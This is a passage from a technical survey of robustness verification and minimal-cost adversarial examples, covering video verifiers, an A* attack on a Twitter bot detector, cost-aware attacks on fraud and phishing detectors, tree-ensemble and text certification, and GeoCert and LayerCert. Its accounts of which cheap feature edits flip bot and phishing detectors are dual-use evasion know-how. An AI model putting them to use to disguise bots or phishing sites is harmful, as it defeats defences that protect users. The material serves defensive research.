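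Tumlin and colleagues tested VolumeStar on ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits. With every pixel in every frame free to change by one grey level out of 255, it verified seven videos, in about 36 seconds each on average. It also verified seven at two and three grey levels, and the other three remained undecided because the approximation was too loose. It needs more memory and time when videos have more frames or larger ones.

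*Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (2025) introduced the method as VideoStar. On 215 traffic-sign videos of 16 frames each, it verified 91% for perturbations of one grey level and 57% for perturbations of three, where it averaged about 17 minutes per video. These figures appear in a comparison in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026).

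Their own method is faster and assumes that an attacker makes the same change in several frames, as a sticker on a road sign would. Suppose a first-layer unit gives a pixel a weight of 3 in one frame and −2 in the next. The unit's input can change by up to 5ε if the pixel's two values can change independently by up to ε each, but only by up to ε if they must change by the same amount. The method computes this first-layer range exactly, then uses intervals or Lipschitz constants for the remaining layers.

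An attacker who must make the same change in every frame is weaker than one who changes each entry independently, because the independent attacker can also make the same change in every frame. Varghese and colleagues call the restricted attacker the more powerful of the two. The restriction makes the bounds tighter, but it also means the certificates cover fewer videos.

The experiments also covered UCF101, reduced to five of its 101 actions and to frames of 32 by 32 pixels. The network classified 74.4% of the videos correctly. With Lipschitz constants after the first layer, the method certified the following shares, taking about half a second per video.

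| Largest change to an entry | Videos certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 67.3% |
| 0.0001 | 48.6% |
| 0.001 | 18.4% |
| 0.01 | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 0% |

If entries run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, which is too small to store in an ordinary video file. For most of these videos, the method can't rule out that a change this small alters the label.

Varghese and colleagues report better results than VideoStar's, in under 0.2 seconds per video. But these come from a variant that samples points from the possible outputs of the first layer, and they say it doesn't give a certificate. One of the results, 99.98%, doesn't correspond to any whole number of videos out of 215.

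None of these results gives a bound comparable with 52.95, because they concern changes to pixels up to a fixed size, and a distance between flows can't be converted into one between pixels without the missing relation. VolumeStar and the method of Varghese and colleagues were also built for networks whose filters span several frames at once, whereas an LSTM processes them in sequence. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applies sets like VolumeStar's to LSTMs, but for audio.

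## A* against a bot detector

In 2018, Kulynych and colleagues used A* to find the fewest changes that make a bot detector classify a Twitter bot as human. Their search has the guarantee that DeepGame's lacks, because a Twitter account can change only in whole steps and the sizes of those steps add up. However, their detector is a logistic regression, not a deep network. It adds up one weight for each property of an account and classifies the account as human if the total is above zero.

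### The transformation graph

The states of the transformation graph are the accounts an attacker could make from the original one. Each edge is one allowed change, with a cost that reflects the effort of making it, and the cost of a path is the sum of its edge costs. Edges can be one-way, for example if an attacker can buy likes but not remove them. An account is a goal if the detector classifies it as human or, in a stricter version of the attack, if it does so with more than 75% confidence.

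The detector uses 11 numerical features, such as the account's age and number of replies, and which of six kinds of app posted its tweets. Kulynych and colleagues sorted the values of each numerical feature into up to 20 buckets and represented the bucket as a list of zeros with a single 1. They represented each kind of app as a pair of entries, one for "used" and one for "not used".

One change moves a feature to the next bucket up or down, or adds or removes a kind of app. Each change turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so it has an L1 length of 2, and the number of changes is half the path cost. The L1 distance between two accounts can be smaller than the path cost, so it doesn't give the number of changes. For example, moving the age up by three buckets takes three changes, for a path cost of 6, but the two accounts are only 2 apart in L1.

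To show why uniform-cost search may be too slow, Kulynych and colleagues describe a toy detector with two features, each of which can rise or fall by up to 30 steps. They bound the size of the graph by 4^30, about 10^18, and calculate that a full search would take 36 years at a nanosecond per state. But 4^30 is the number of sequences of 30 moves, and many sequences lead to the same account. Each feature has 61 possible values, so there are only 61² = 3,721 distinct states, and searching them all at the same speed would take less than four microseconds.

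The real detector has a much larger graph, with up to about 1.3 × 10^16 states, but the graph is small near the original account. An account has at most 28 neighbours, far fewer than an image has on DeepGame's grid. At most 389 accounts are two changes away from the original, and at most about 25,000 are four changes away.

### Why the guarantee holds

Kulynych and colleagues get the estimate from a simpler problem, in which the input can be any list of numbers, even one that doesn't describe a possible account. The estimate is the distance from the current account to the nearest such list that meets the goal. Every account is also a list of numbers, so every goal account is at least this far away. By the triangle inequality, the cost of a path to a goal account is at least the distance to that account, so the estimate never exceeds the remaining path cost.

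The program sets the estimate to zero at goals, and the cost so far is a sum of edge costs, so A*'s optimality proof applies in every norm. DeepGame's total instead uses the distance from the original, which in L2 is not the sum of the edge costs along the path. Any lower bound on the continuous distance also works as an estimate, including one from a bounded verifier.

The paper's table of scoring rules mistakenly adds the estimate to the cost of the last edge instead of the cost of the whole path. The program evidently used the whole path, because the paper reports that the weight in weighted A* greatly changed the order of the search. All edges in the experiment cost the same, so under the printed rule the weight would have had no effect on that order.

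### The estimate for a linear model

A linear model has the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A change Δ to the input alters the score by w·Δ, which is at most the size of Δ times the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖*. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a change of size at least

|f(x)| / ‖w‖*.

Without restrictions on the input, some change of exactly this size is enough. For L1, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, because changing only the entry with that weight moves the score furthest for a given L1 size. For L2 it is the L2 norm of the weights, and for L∞ it is the sum of their absolute values.

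Suppose a detector has two features with two buckets each. "Few replies" has weight −1.0 and "many replies" 0.9, while "new account" has −0.6 and "old account" 0.8. The constant is −0.9. A new account with few replies has a score of −1.0 − 0.6 − 0.9 = −2.5, so the detector classifies it as a bot. The L1 estimate is 2.5 / 1.0 = 2.5. Changing one feature's bucket adds 2 to the L1 distance, so the attacker needs at least two changes. Two changes are enough because an old account with many replies has a score of 0.8.

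The continuous solution in this example lowers the "few replies" entry from 1 to −1.5, a value no real account could have. If every entry must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker has to spread the change over several entries, and the estimate rises to 2.75. The proof still holds under such restrictions as long as every possible account satisfies them.

### Results for 41 accounts

Kulynych and colleagues used 1,289 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, which people had labelled as bots or humans. The detector classified 88% of accounts correctly, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common label. It classified 41 of the 129 test accounts as bots, and A* searched for the smallest change to each one that would make the detector classify it as human.

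On average, 2.2 changes were enough to flip the detector's decision, and 3.9 to reach 75% confidence. The detector was 12% confident that one account, which posted through a browser, a mobile app and apps labelled "other", was human. Removing the "other" apps and lowering the number of retweets by one bucket raised this to 58%.

A* expanded up to 32 times fewer accounts than uniform-cost search in the basic attack, and 2 to 31 times fewer in the high-confidence attack. Uniform-cost search still finished sooner in some cases, which Kulynych and colleagues attribute to their Python code. A more general reason is that A* computes an estimate for every account it generates, whereas uniform-cost search only queries the detector about accounts it removes from the frontier.

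The minimal path costs were up to 26 times the continuous L1 distance. Certificates based on the continuous distance can therefore greatly understate how hard it is to disguise an account. The largest ratios come from accounts close to the decision boundary, where the continuous distance is almost zero but the attacker still has to make at least one whole change.

For the high-confidence attack, the reported ratio goes up to 486, but this probably compares the cost of reaching 75% confidence with the distance to the 50% boundary, which is the distance the printed formula gives. Reaching 75% confidence requires a score of ln 3, or about 1.1, so every bot's score has to rise by at least that much. Given the reported mean and standard deviation, no account needed more than 21 changes, at a cost of 42. If the ratio used the distance to 75% confidence, a value of 486 would therefore require a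 weight of more than 12. With the paper's average estimate of 2.18, typical scores would then be around 28 in size, but the accounts it lists have scores no larger than about 6.

If A* used the same formula, its estimate was higher than the continuous distance to the 75% boundary for accounts between about 63% and 75% confidence. The minima would still be correct, because any account that isn't yet a goal needs at least one more change, which has an L1 length of 2, and the estimate in this range is at most about 1.9. That limit follows from the example above, where two changes with a total L1 length of 4 raised the score by 2.32. The largest weight is therefore at least 0.58, and the estimate is at most 1.1 / 0.58.

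### Estimates smaller than one step

Kulynych and colleagues repeated the basic attack with edge costs and estimates in L2 and L∞. All changes still have equal cost, so the minimum number of changes stays the same. But the size of the estimates relative to the cost of one change differs greatly between norms.

| Norm | Cost of one change | Average estimate | Average estimate, in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
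| L1 | 2 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.059 | 0.06 |

The L1 estimate consistently gave the fastest search. With the L2 and L∞ estimates, A* expanded fewer accounts than uniform-cost search but took about as long. These estimates are mostly below the cost of one change, so A* often has to search all of one depth before going deeper, as DeepGame does with loose Lipschitz constants.

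The comparison also includes a "random search", which the paper describes as A* with a random number between 0 and 2 as its estimate. It returned adversarial examples that cost up to 11 times the minimum, which A* as described couldn't do. Reaching a goal from any other account takes at least one change of cost 2, so a random number between 0 and 2 never overestimates the remaining cost from that account. Even if the program also gave goals a random estimate, the search could return at most one change more than the minimum. The baseline must have worked in some other way, perhaps by ignoring the cost so far.

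### Faster searches without proof of a minimum

Weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate by a constant, found the true minimum for every account in the basic attack, with weights of 2, 3, 5 and 10. In the high-confidence attack, a few results cost more than the minimum, but at most 1.2 times as much. A weight of 5 cut the running time by three orders of magnitude. For that weight, the theory guarantees only that the result costs at most five times the minimum, but there are few opportunities for error when two or three changes are usually enough.

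Hill climbing keeps only the best-scoring account at each step, so it can't go back to an earlier alternative. It was much faster than A* and did about as well as weighted A* with a weight of 10. However, it gives no lower bound, and only the exact searches showed that its answers were minimal.

Kulynych and colleagues also attacked a non-linear support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which was also 88% accurate. They replaced the weights in the formula with the gradient of the score at the current account. This treats the model as linear, so the estimate can overshoot if the score changes faster elsewhere. Uniform-cost search confirmed that A* had found the minimum in every case tested, but the estimate still isn't guaranteed to be admissible. Computing the gradients took so long that A* saved no time unless the weight on the estimate was above 2.

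In another experiment, the classifier predicts from encrypted traffic whether someone is visiting a monitored website, and the user adds dummy packets to fool it. Kulynych and colleagues had no admissible estimate for this problem, so they used hill climbing instead of A*. It succeeded for all 577 recorded visits, adding 12 packets on average and 52 at most, while existing defences added up to 3,000. The hill-climbing counts are upper bounds on the number of packets needed.

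### What a deep network would require

Kulynych and colleagues checked whether the adversarial examples for the logistic regression also fooled two small neural networks, but they didn't run A* against any neural network. In the basic attack, 49% of the examples fooled one network and 38% fooled the other. In the high-confidence attack, the rates were 84% and 95%. An example that also fools a network gives an upper bound on the distance to that network's closest adversarial example, but a closer one may exist.

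To run on a deep network with the same guarantee, A* would need a lower bound on the continuous distance at every account it generates. A verifier could compute each bound, but at ten seconds per call, the 28 neighbours of one account would take almost five minutes. Uniform-cost search could run the network on all of them almost at once. Even an exact verifier would return only the continuous distance, which for the logistic regression was up to 26 times smaller than the real cost.

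A global Lipschitz constant takes less computation because the program calculates it only once. But the resulting estimate exceeds the cost of one change only if the margin is more than twice the L1 constant.

A* wasn't strictly necessary for the logistic regression. Both the score and the cost are sums over separate features, so standard dynamic programming can go through the features one at a time and record the highest score reachable with each number of changes. This takes a few thousand additions per account. A deep network doesn't split up this way, so the search is needed more there, but the estimate is also harder to compute.

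### Minimal-cost search on other tabular data

Uniform-cost search needs no estimate, so it works with any classifier and any non-negative edge costs if the graph is small enough. Kulynych and colleagues used it to price attacks in dollars. They assumed an attacker could buy tweets and replies for $2 each and likes and retweets for $0.025 each, but not remove any. The search could flip the decision for 70% of the bots, at an average cost of $35.70, and reach 75% confidence for 19%, at an average of $57.60.

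These prices are lower bounds, and some are very loose. Two of the features are averages per tweet but are priced in the graph as if they were totals. Raising an account's average by three likes costs $0.075 in the graph. If the account has 20 tweets, the attacker would need 60 likes, which cost $1.50.

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) applied uniform-cost search to TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, which they trained to detect fraudulent card payments. The attacker could change only the card type, email domain and device type, so the graph was small enough to search exactly.

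They compared these minima with a greedy method that always makes the change with the largest gain in score per unit of cost. On TabNet, the greedy attacks cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all models, the median ratio was 1 and the average was 1.80, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. Hill climbing's success on 41 Twitter accounts therefore doesn't generalize to every model. Kireev and colleagues also tested a method they call A*, but it uses the classifier's confidence as its estimate and keeps only one candidate at a time, so it has no guarantee on cost.

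In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026), Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues used uniform-cost search on detectors with 30 features, each of which looks suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Moving a feature one level towards "legitimate" costs 1 if the attacker can do it within a day, and 4 if it takes weeks, as with the age of a web domain. They tested logistic regression and three kinds of tree ensemble on 300 phishing sites. The median minimal cost was 2 for all four models, and the search took a median of 0.3 seconds per site. Three features accounted for between 78% and 98% of the edits.

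Exact search can also prove that no attack exists within a budget. When Allagan and colleagues kept only eight features and ruled out making the slow features fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of sites couldn't evade the tree ensembles at any cost up to 18. The resulting search graph has at most 3^8 = 6,561 states.

They also write that no classifier can do better unless the features or costs change, but their proof doesn't show this, because it assumes that many sites can already evade the classifier in question with one low-cost change. A different classifier could rely less on the features that cost little to change, although it might then detect fewer phishing sites.

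Other recent work on tabular data has mostly measured how often attacks succeed. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports success rates within fixed L∞ limits and notes that some of the changes may not be possible in real network traffic. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) adapts existing attacks so that the changed records stay valid. Neither approach proves that an adversarial example is the closest one.

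### A* on tree ensembles

A* with an admissible estimate has worked well on tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced VERITAS, which searches combinations of leaves instead of inputs. Each leaf covers a box of inputs and contributes a fixed amount to the score. VERITAS chooses one leaf per tree and requires their boxes to overlap, so that some input reaches every chosen leaf.

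VERITAS searches for the highest score a wrong label can get within a fixed L∞ distance of the original input. Because the search is for a maximum, an admissible estimate must never be too low. VERITAS adds the values of the leaves already chosen to the highest value among the compatible leaves in each remaining tree. For example, if the first leaf contributes −0.5 and the best compatible leaves in the two remaining trees contribute 0.3 and 0.1, no completion of this choice can score above −0.1. If every partial choice has an upper bound below zero, no input within that distance gets the wrong label.

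A binary search over the distance then narrows down the closest adversarial example. On MNIST, with 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit, Devos and colleagues ran 1,260 such searches, with a limit of ten seconds per step, and proved the minimal distance in 99% of them. The estimate takes little compute because each tree has only a few leaves, each with a known output. The compute the search needs depends on the number of trees and leaves, so VERITAS doesn't need a grid of images.

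### Text

Text is also discrete, but each state has far more neighbours. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) gives a procedure that finds the best adversarial text by trying all combinations of allowed substitutions. A more practical version keeps only the most promising texts at each step, so it may miss the best one. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, proved an approximation guarantee for a local search over substitutions, but the result may not be optimal.

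A* would need a lower bound on the number of remaining edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) provides one for small convolutional networks. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into another. The paper's method, LipsLev, calculates an upper limit on how much one such edit can change the margin, then divides the margin by this limit. If the result is 1.4, one edit can't change the label, so a search could use 2 as its estimate.

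On a set of news articles, LipsLev certified 38.8% of texts against any single edit, in about 0.01 seconds each. Checking every possible edit showed that 62.1% were actually robust, but took 29 seconds per text. One article can have up to 85,686 neighbours, so a good estimate could save a lot of computation.

However, getting a useful bound made the classifier much less accurate. On film reviews, a normally trained network was 87% accurate, but one edit could change its margin by up to 129 according to the bound, and LipsLev certified no texts. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues limited this change to 1 during training, accuracy fell to 67%, and LipsLev certified 7% of texts. The method also doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers have no global Lipschitz constant, and most first group characters into tokens, so a bound would also have to account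 for how one edit changes the grouping.

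## GeoCert: searching linear regions instead of a grid

GeoCert finds the maximum safe radius over all inputs, not just those on a grid. Jordan and colleagues published it in 2019 for ReLU networks. It searches regions of the input space in which the network is a linear function, much as VERITAS searches combinations of tree leaves instead of inputs. It works with L1, L2 and L∞ distances, but not L0.

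### Linear regions

A ReLU unit is off and outputs 0 when its input z is negative, and it is on and outputs z when z is positive. Once we fix which units are on, every layer only multiplies by constants and adds, so the scores are linear functions of the input.

The inputs that share one on/off pattern form a region. Each unit contributes a linear inequality, either z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, so the region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides called facets, such as a polygon or a cube. Crossing a facet switches one unit on or off. Two units can switch at the same facet only if their weights line up exactly, which has probability zero for randomly drawn weights.

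The margin is linear within a region, so the decision boundary is flat there. Where the boundary passes through a region, it cuts off the part with the wrong label and leaves a new side, called a boundary facet.

Jordan and colleagues prove that the regions form a polyhedral complex, meaning that any two regions that touch share a complete face. This limits the number of flat pieces in the decision boundary. The outline of a union of k arbitrary polytopes in n dimensions can have about k^(n−1) flat pieces, even if each polytope has only two sides. In a polyhedral complex, the outline has at most as many pieces as the polytopes have facets in total.

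An example network has two inputs, x and y, and two ReLU units, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, y − 2). Its margin is 2 − max(0, x − 1) − 4 max(0, y − 2). The original input is (0, 0).

| Region | Inputs | Margin | Label changes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | x < 1, y < 2 | 2 | nowhere |
| right | x > 1, y < 2 | 3 − x | x = 3 |
| top | x < 1, y > 2 | 10 − 4y | y = 2.5 |
| corner | x > 1, y > 2 | 11 − x − 4y | x + 4y = 11 |

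### The algorithm

GeoCert keeps a queue of facets, ordered by the distance from the original input to each facet's nearest point.

1. Run the network on the original input and note which units are on. This pattern gives the inequalities of the region that contains the input.
2. Compute the distance to each facet of the region and put the facets in the queue.
3. Remove the nearest facet from the queue.
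4. If it is a boundary facet, stop and return its distance.
5. Otherwise, switch the facet's unit to get the region on the other side. If the search hasn't explored that region, add its facets to the queue. Return to step 3.

The program computes each region only when the search reaches it, so it never needs a full list of regions. The search in the example uses L2 distance and runs as follows.

| Facet removed | Region explored | Queue afterwards | Smallest distance |
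|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | start | start–right 1; start–top 2 | 1 |
| start–right | right | start–top 2; right–corner 2.24; boundary at x = 3, 3 | 2 |
| start–top | top | right–corner 2.24; top–corner 2.24; boundary at y = 2.5, 2.5; boundary at x = 3, 3 | 2.24 |
| right–corner | corner | top–corner 2.24; boundary at y = 2.5, 2.5; boundary in the corner, 2.69; boundary at x = 3, 3 | 2.24 |
| top–corner | none, both sides explored | the three boundary facets | 2.5 |
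| boundary at y = 2.5 | search stops | | 2.5 |

The boundary at x = 3 enters the queue first, but the search continues and finds a closer one at y = 2.5, so the maximum safe radius is 2.5. On a grid with step size 1, the closest adversarial example is (0, 3), so the grid radius is 3.

### Why the result covers every input

The straight line from the original input to the nearest point where the label changes has length ρ, the maximum safe radius. The line starts in an explored region. Until the search stops, it must leave the explored regions through some facet, either into an unexplored region or at the decision boundary. That facet is still in the queue, because the search explores the far side of every ordinary facet it removes.

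The line crosses this facet at a distance of at most ρ, and the facet's nearest point is no farther than the crossing. The smallest distance in the queue is therefore always at most ρ, so a run stopped early still gives a valid lower bound on ρ. When the search removes a boundary facet, that facet's distance is at most ρ, and it must be exactly ρ because no part of the decision boundary is closer than that.

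This is the same proof as for A*, with the state waiting in the queue replaced by the facet that the path crosses. Every input lies in a region or on a facet, so the proof covers all inputs, including those between grid points. Jordan and colleagues also show that facets leave the queue in order of increasing distance, so the lower bound never decreases.

The proof assumes exact distances, but GeoCert computes them with numerical solvers, so its results are exact only up to the solver's tolerance and the computer's rounding.

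### Adding a Lipschitz estimate

With distance alone, GeoCert is a uniform-cost search. It has to explore every region that comes closer than the maximum safe radius, including regions where the margin is wide. Jordan and colleagues therefore offer a second version that gives each point v the value

‖v − x₀‖ + the smallest of (margin over rival j at v) / Lⱼ.

Here x₀ is the original input and Lⱼ is a Lipschitz constant for the margin over rival label j. A facet's priority is the formula's lowest value on that facet. The search is now A* because it adds an estimate of the remaining distance to the distance so far.

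DeepGame's sum can exceed the true distance in L2 because its path turns corners on the grid. GeoCert's proof avoids this by using only points on the straight line to the closest adversarial example. In every norm, a point a fraction t of the way along this line is tρ from the start and (1 − t)ρ from the end, because scaling a change scales its norm by the same factor. The margin over the label at the far end falls to zero over the remaining (1 − t)ρ, so the estimate is at most (1 − t)ρ, and adding the distance from the start gives at most ρ. The facet that the line crosses therefore has a priority of at most ρ, and the earlier proof still applies.

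For example, at the midpoint of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum is 0.707 + 0.707 = 1.414, the L2 distance between the two points.

GeoCert's estimate, unlike DeepGame's, is zero at every goal without any correction. On a boundary facet, the margin over some rival class is zero and no other margin is negative, so the priority equals the distance.

In the two-input example, 5 is a valid Lipschitz constant for the margin (the smallest is about 4.12). The estimate at the original input gives a lower bound of 2 / 5 = 0.4 before the search begins. The smallest value in the queue is then 1.4, followed by 2.4 and 2.5, and the search stops at 2.5. It never explores the corner, because both facets leading there have a priority of 2.64.

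Fast-Lip can provide the constants, which it computes for a ball around the original input. Such local constants usually need a cap, but GeoCert can avoid it if it already has an adversarial example at some distance U and the constants hold throughout the ball of radius U. This works because the closest adversarial example and the whole line to it are then in the ball.

Jordan and colleagues get U from a quick attack. It follows gradients from several random starting points near the image until the label changes, then uses binary search to move back towards the original image. Restricting the search to the ball also reduces the work, since a unit that can't switch inside the ball has no facet there.

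### The cost of each facet

Finding the distance to a facet requires solving a linear program for the L1 or L∞ norm and a quadratic program for L2. Both are convex, so a solver can find the true minimum efficiently. But a region can have as many facets as the network has ReLU units, and GeoCert may have to solve a program for each one.

The Lipschitz estimate makes the priority harder to compute. With one rival label, the margin is linear on the facet and computing the priority is still a convex problem. With several rivals, the function to minimise is the lowest of several convex functions, which is generally not convex because each rival can add its own local minimum. GeoCert then solves one program per rival, or nine per facet for ten digits, and takes the smallest result.

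One variant reduces computation by giving a priority to each region instead of each facet. It needs one feasibility check per possible facet and one minimisation per rival label. For a region with 40 possible facets and ten labels, it solves 49 programs instead of 360.

### Results on small networks

Jordan and colleagues trained networks with 40 and 70 hidden ReLU units on MNIST digits. They measured the average number of regions that GeoCert explored before it found the exact radius, using 50 images.

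| Network | Labels | Regions, distance only | Regions, with Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 units | two digits | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 40 units | two digits | 25.6 | 15.3 |
| 70 units | ten digits | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| 40 units | ten digits | 90.3 | 27.5 |

Forty units have about 10^12 possible on/off patterns, so these counts are very low. The L1 penalty used to train the networks in the paper's timing experiment probably helped, because it pushed their weights towards zero, which tends to leave fewer units that can switch.

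The timing experiment used 128 images of the digits 1 and 7 to compare GeoCert with Fast-Lip and a mixed-integer solver, which is an exact verifier like GeoCert.

| Network and norm | Fast-Lip lower bound | Exact radius | GeoCert, seconds | Mixed-integer solver, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 units, L∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 40 units, L∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 70 units, L2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
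| 40 units, L2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 | 5.8 |

The mixed-integer solver was always faster than GeoCert, by a factor of 1.2 to 6. Fast-Lip took about a hundredth of a second and certified 71% to 83% of the true radius. On images that Jordan and colleagues also attacked with CW, the closest adversarial examples were on average 31.6% closer than those CW found.

They argue that GeoCert's main advantage is the lower bound it provides under a time limit. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither of the two exact methods, GeoCert and a mixed-integer solver, finished in five minutes. For five random images, GeoCert's L2 lower bounds at that point ranged from 1.356 to 2.499, which was 3% to 28% above Fast-Lip's. The mixed-integer solver's bounds were 1.0 or 2.0, lower than GeoCert's in all five cases.

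This comparison is unfair to the solver, which tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. A bound of 2.0 means that it verified 2 but didn't verify 4 in time. It might have been able to verify 2.3, but it didn't test that radius. The improvement over Fast-Lip is more informative, because GeoCert starts from Fast-Lip's bound and can only raise it.

### LayerCert: exploring layer by layer

*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduced LayerCert, which gives the same answer as GeoCert with fewer and smaller programs. LayerCert uses the order of the layers, which GeoCert ignores. The units in the first layer cut the whole input space along flat planes, the units in the second layer then cut each of the resulting pieces, and so on.

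LayerCert's queue holds pieces from every layer, ordered by distance. When it removes a piece, it adds the neighbouring pieces from the same layer that lie within the same larger piece. It also adds one smaller piece from the next layer, which contains the removed piece's nearest point and so has the same distance. It looks for the decision boundary only in pieces from the last layer, which are the full linear regions.

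In an example by Lim and colleagues, two first-layer units divide the plane into quadrants, and one second-layer unit divides three of the quadrants in two, making seven regions. Both methods must explore all seven because the decision boundary is far away. GeoCert computes nine facet distances, since it can reach some regions through more than one facet. LayerCert computes six, one for each time it enters a new piece. LayerCert's programs for first-layer pieces are also smaller, because they leave out the second-layer unit.

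Lim and colleagues prove that this holds generally when both methods order the queue by distance alone. Apart from ties, each program that LayerCert solves corresponds to a different GeoCert program that includes all of its constraints.

The layers also allow LayerCert to discard many regions at once. It can bound the margin over a piece with interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each unit. If the lower bound is positive, the piece contains no adversarial example, and LayerCert drops it along with all the smaller pieces inside it. LayerCert can also use the verifier CROWN to find a linear function that never exceeds the margin. The label can change only where this function is zero or negative, so the search starts at the nearest such point and ignores points where the function is positive.

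The experiments covered 12 networks that distinguish 1s from 7s, with two to five hidden layers of mostly 20 to 50 units. Each method had 1,800 seconds per image and searched up to an L∞ distance of 0.3. The table gives the average number of programs and time over 100 images for four of the networks.

| Hidden layers | GeoCert | GeoCert with Lipschitz estimate | LayerCert | LayerCert with both kinds of bound |
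|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 3,298 (212 s) | 1,055 (90 s) | 1,618 (63 s) | 613 (23 s) |
| 5 × 30 | 393 (96 s) | 216 (70 s) | 177 (22 s) | 117 (14 s) |
| 2 × 50 | 1,740 (253 s) | 507 (118 s) | 1,620 (112 s) | 378 (24 s) |
| 4 × 50 | 815 (336 s) | 510 (269 s) | 826 (100 s) | 422 (54 s) |

Across all 12 networks, LayerCert with both bounds was 1.9 to 6.5 times as fast as GeoCert with the Lipschitz estimate. The averages count an unfinished run as 1,800 seconds, so they understate the time some methods would have needed. On the 4 × 50 network, plain LayerCert solved more programs than GeoCert despite the theorem, probably because some runs didn't finish and a faster method solves more programs before time runs out.

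The Lipschitz estimate reduced the number of programs GeoCert solved on every network, but it didn't always save time. On a network with layers of 10, 50 and 10 units, the number fell from 48.8 to 39.4 while the time rose from 3.7 to 4.2 seconds. These networks have only two labels, and networks with more labels would need extra programs for the additional rivals.

In L2, LayerCert was up to 40 times as fast as GeoCert with the Lipschitz estimate, but Lim and colleagues attribute part of the speedup to their solvers. They had replaced GeoCert's commercial solver with free ones, which often failed on the quadratic programs, so a much slower backup had to be used. In the most extreme case, LayerCert solved half as many programs, so the remaining factor of 20 came from the time per program.

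### Replacing facets with planes

Another way to save time is to measure the distance to the whole plane containing a facet instead of to the facet itself, because a short formula gives the distance to a plane without a solver. The plane is never farther away than the facet, so the result is still a lower bound. In the two-input example, the facet between the top and the corner is 2.24 from the original input, but it lies on the line x = 1, which is only 1 away.

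*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to check whether a network's label stays the same within a fixed radius of an input. The tool searches every region that might come within the radius. If the plane of a decision boundary is within the radius, the tool runs the network on the plane's nearest point to the input. If the label there is different, the point is an adversarial example. Otherwise the point may lie outside the region, where the plane isn't the real boundary, and the tool returns "unknown".

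They compared their tool with GeoCert on 100 MNIST images, with an L2 radius of 0.25 and a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Hidden layers | GeoCert, median seconds | GeoCert, timed out | Planes, median seconds | Planes, timed out | Planes, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 11.0 | 9 | 0.012 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 × 20 | 78.9 | 42 | 0.17 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 × 20 | over 120 | 80 | 7.4 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 × 40 | over 120 | 73 | 6.7 | 37 | 3 |

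The new tool was far faster, partly because it can process many planes at once on a graphics processor. But faster distance calculations only reduce the time per region, so both methods are still limited by the number of regions within the radius. Going from three layers to nine raised the number of time-outs from 9 to 80 for GeoCert and from 1 to 37 for the new tool.

Training can reduce that number. Fromherz and colleagues also tested networks trained to keep both facets and decision boundaries away from the training examples. On such a network with 20 layers of 100 units, trained on pictures of clothing, their tool finished on all 100 images, while GeoCert timed out on 50. They also verified a CIFAR-10 convolutional network that had been regularised even more strongly, but the regularisation made it less accurate.

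### The number of regions

Finding the closest point of the decision boundary within one region is easy. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty for ReLU networks to the number of relevant regions and how their boundary pieces fit together. In the worst case, this number grows exponentially with the number of units. Lim and colleagues cite a bound on the expected number, which is exponential in the number of units or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller. The small networks in these experiments have fewer units than the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, so for them the bound is exponential in the number of units.

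With few inputs, it is feasible to list the regions of much larger networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an algorithm that lists all regions in time roughly proportional to n^(hd), for h hidden layers of n units and d inputs, but for two hidden layers of 256 units and eight inputs, n^(hd) is already about 10^38.

Real networks can have far fewer regions than that. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) listed all the regions of a control network of this size over a bounded set of inputs. They found 6,370,164 regions in under 16 minutes on a 64-core processor, while two competing tools had not finished after an hour. Another control network with eight inputs and two layers of 64 units had only 734 regions.

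Hyperlyve crosses facets as GeoCert does and works through the layers as LayerCert does. Pieces of the same layer don't overlap, so processor cores can divide them up without coordinating. Hyperlyve also handles networks in which several units switch at the same facet, by switching them all together. Yarbrough and colleagues need this because they use the regions to prove that a controlled system returns to a resting state, and their method deliberately makes many facets meet at that state. One competing tool gave wrong results on such networks.

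Hyperlyve doesn't explore regions in order of distance. Listing every region would still give the maximum safe radius, which is the distance to the nearest boundary facet, but a search in order of distance can stop at that facet, usually after exploring only a small fraction of the regions.

### FairProof and secret networks

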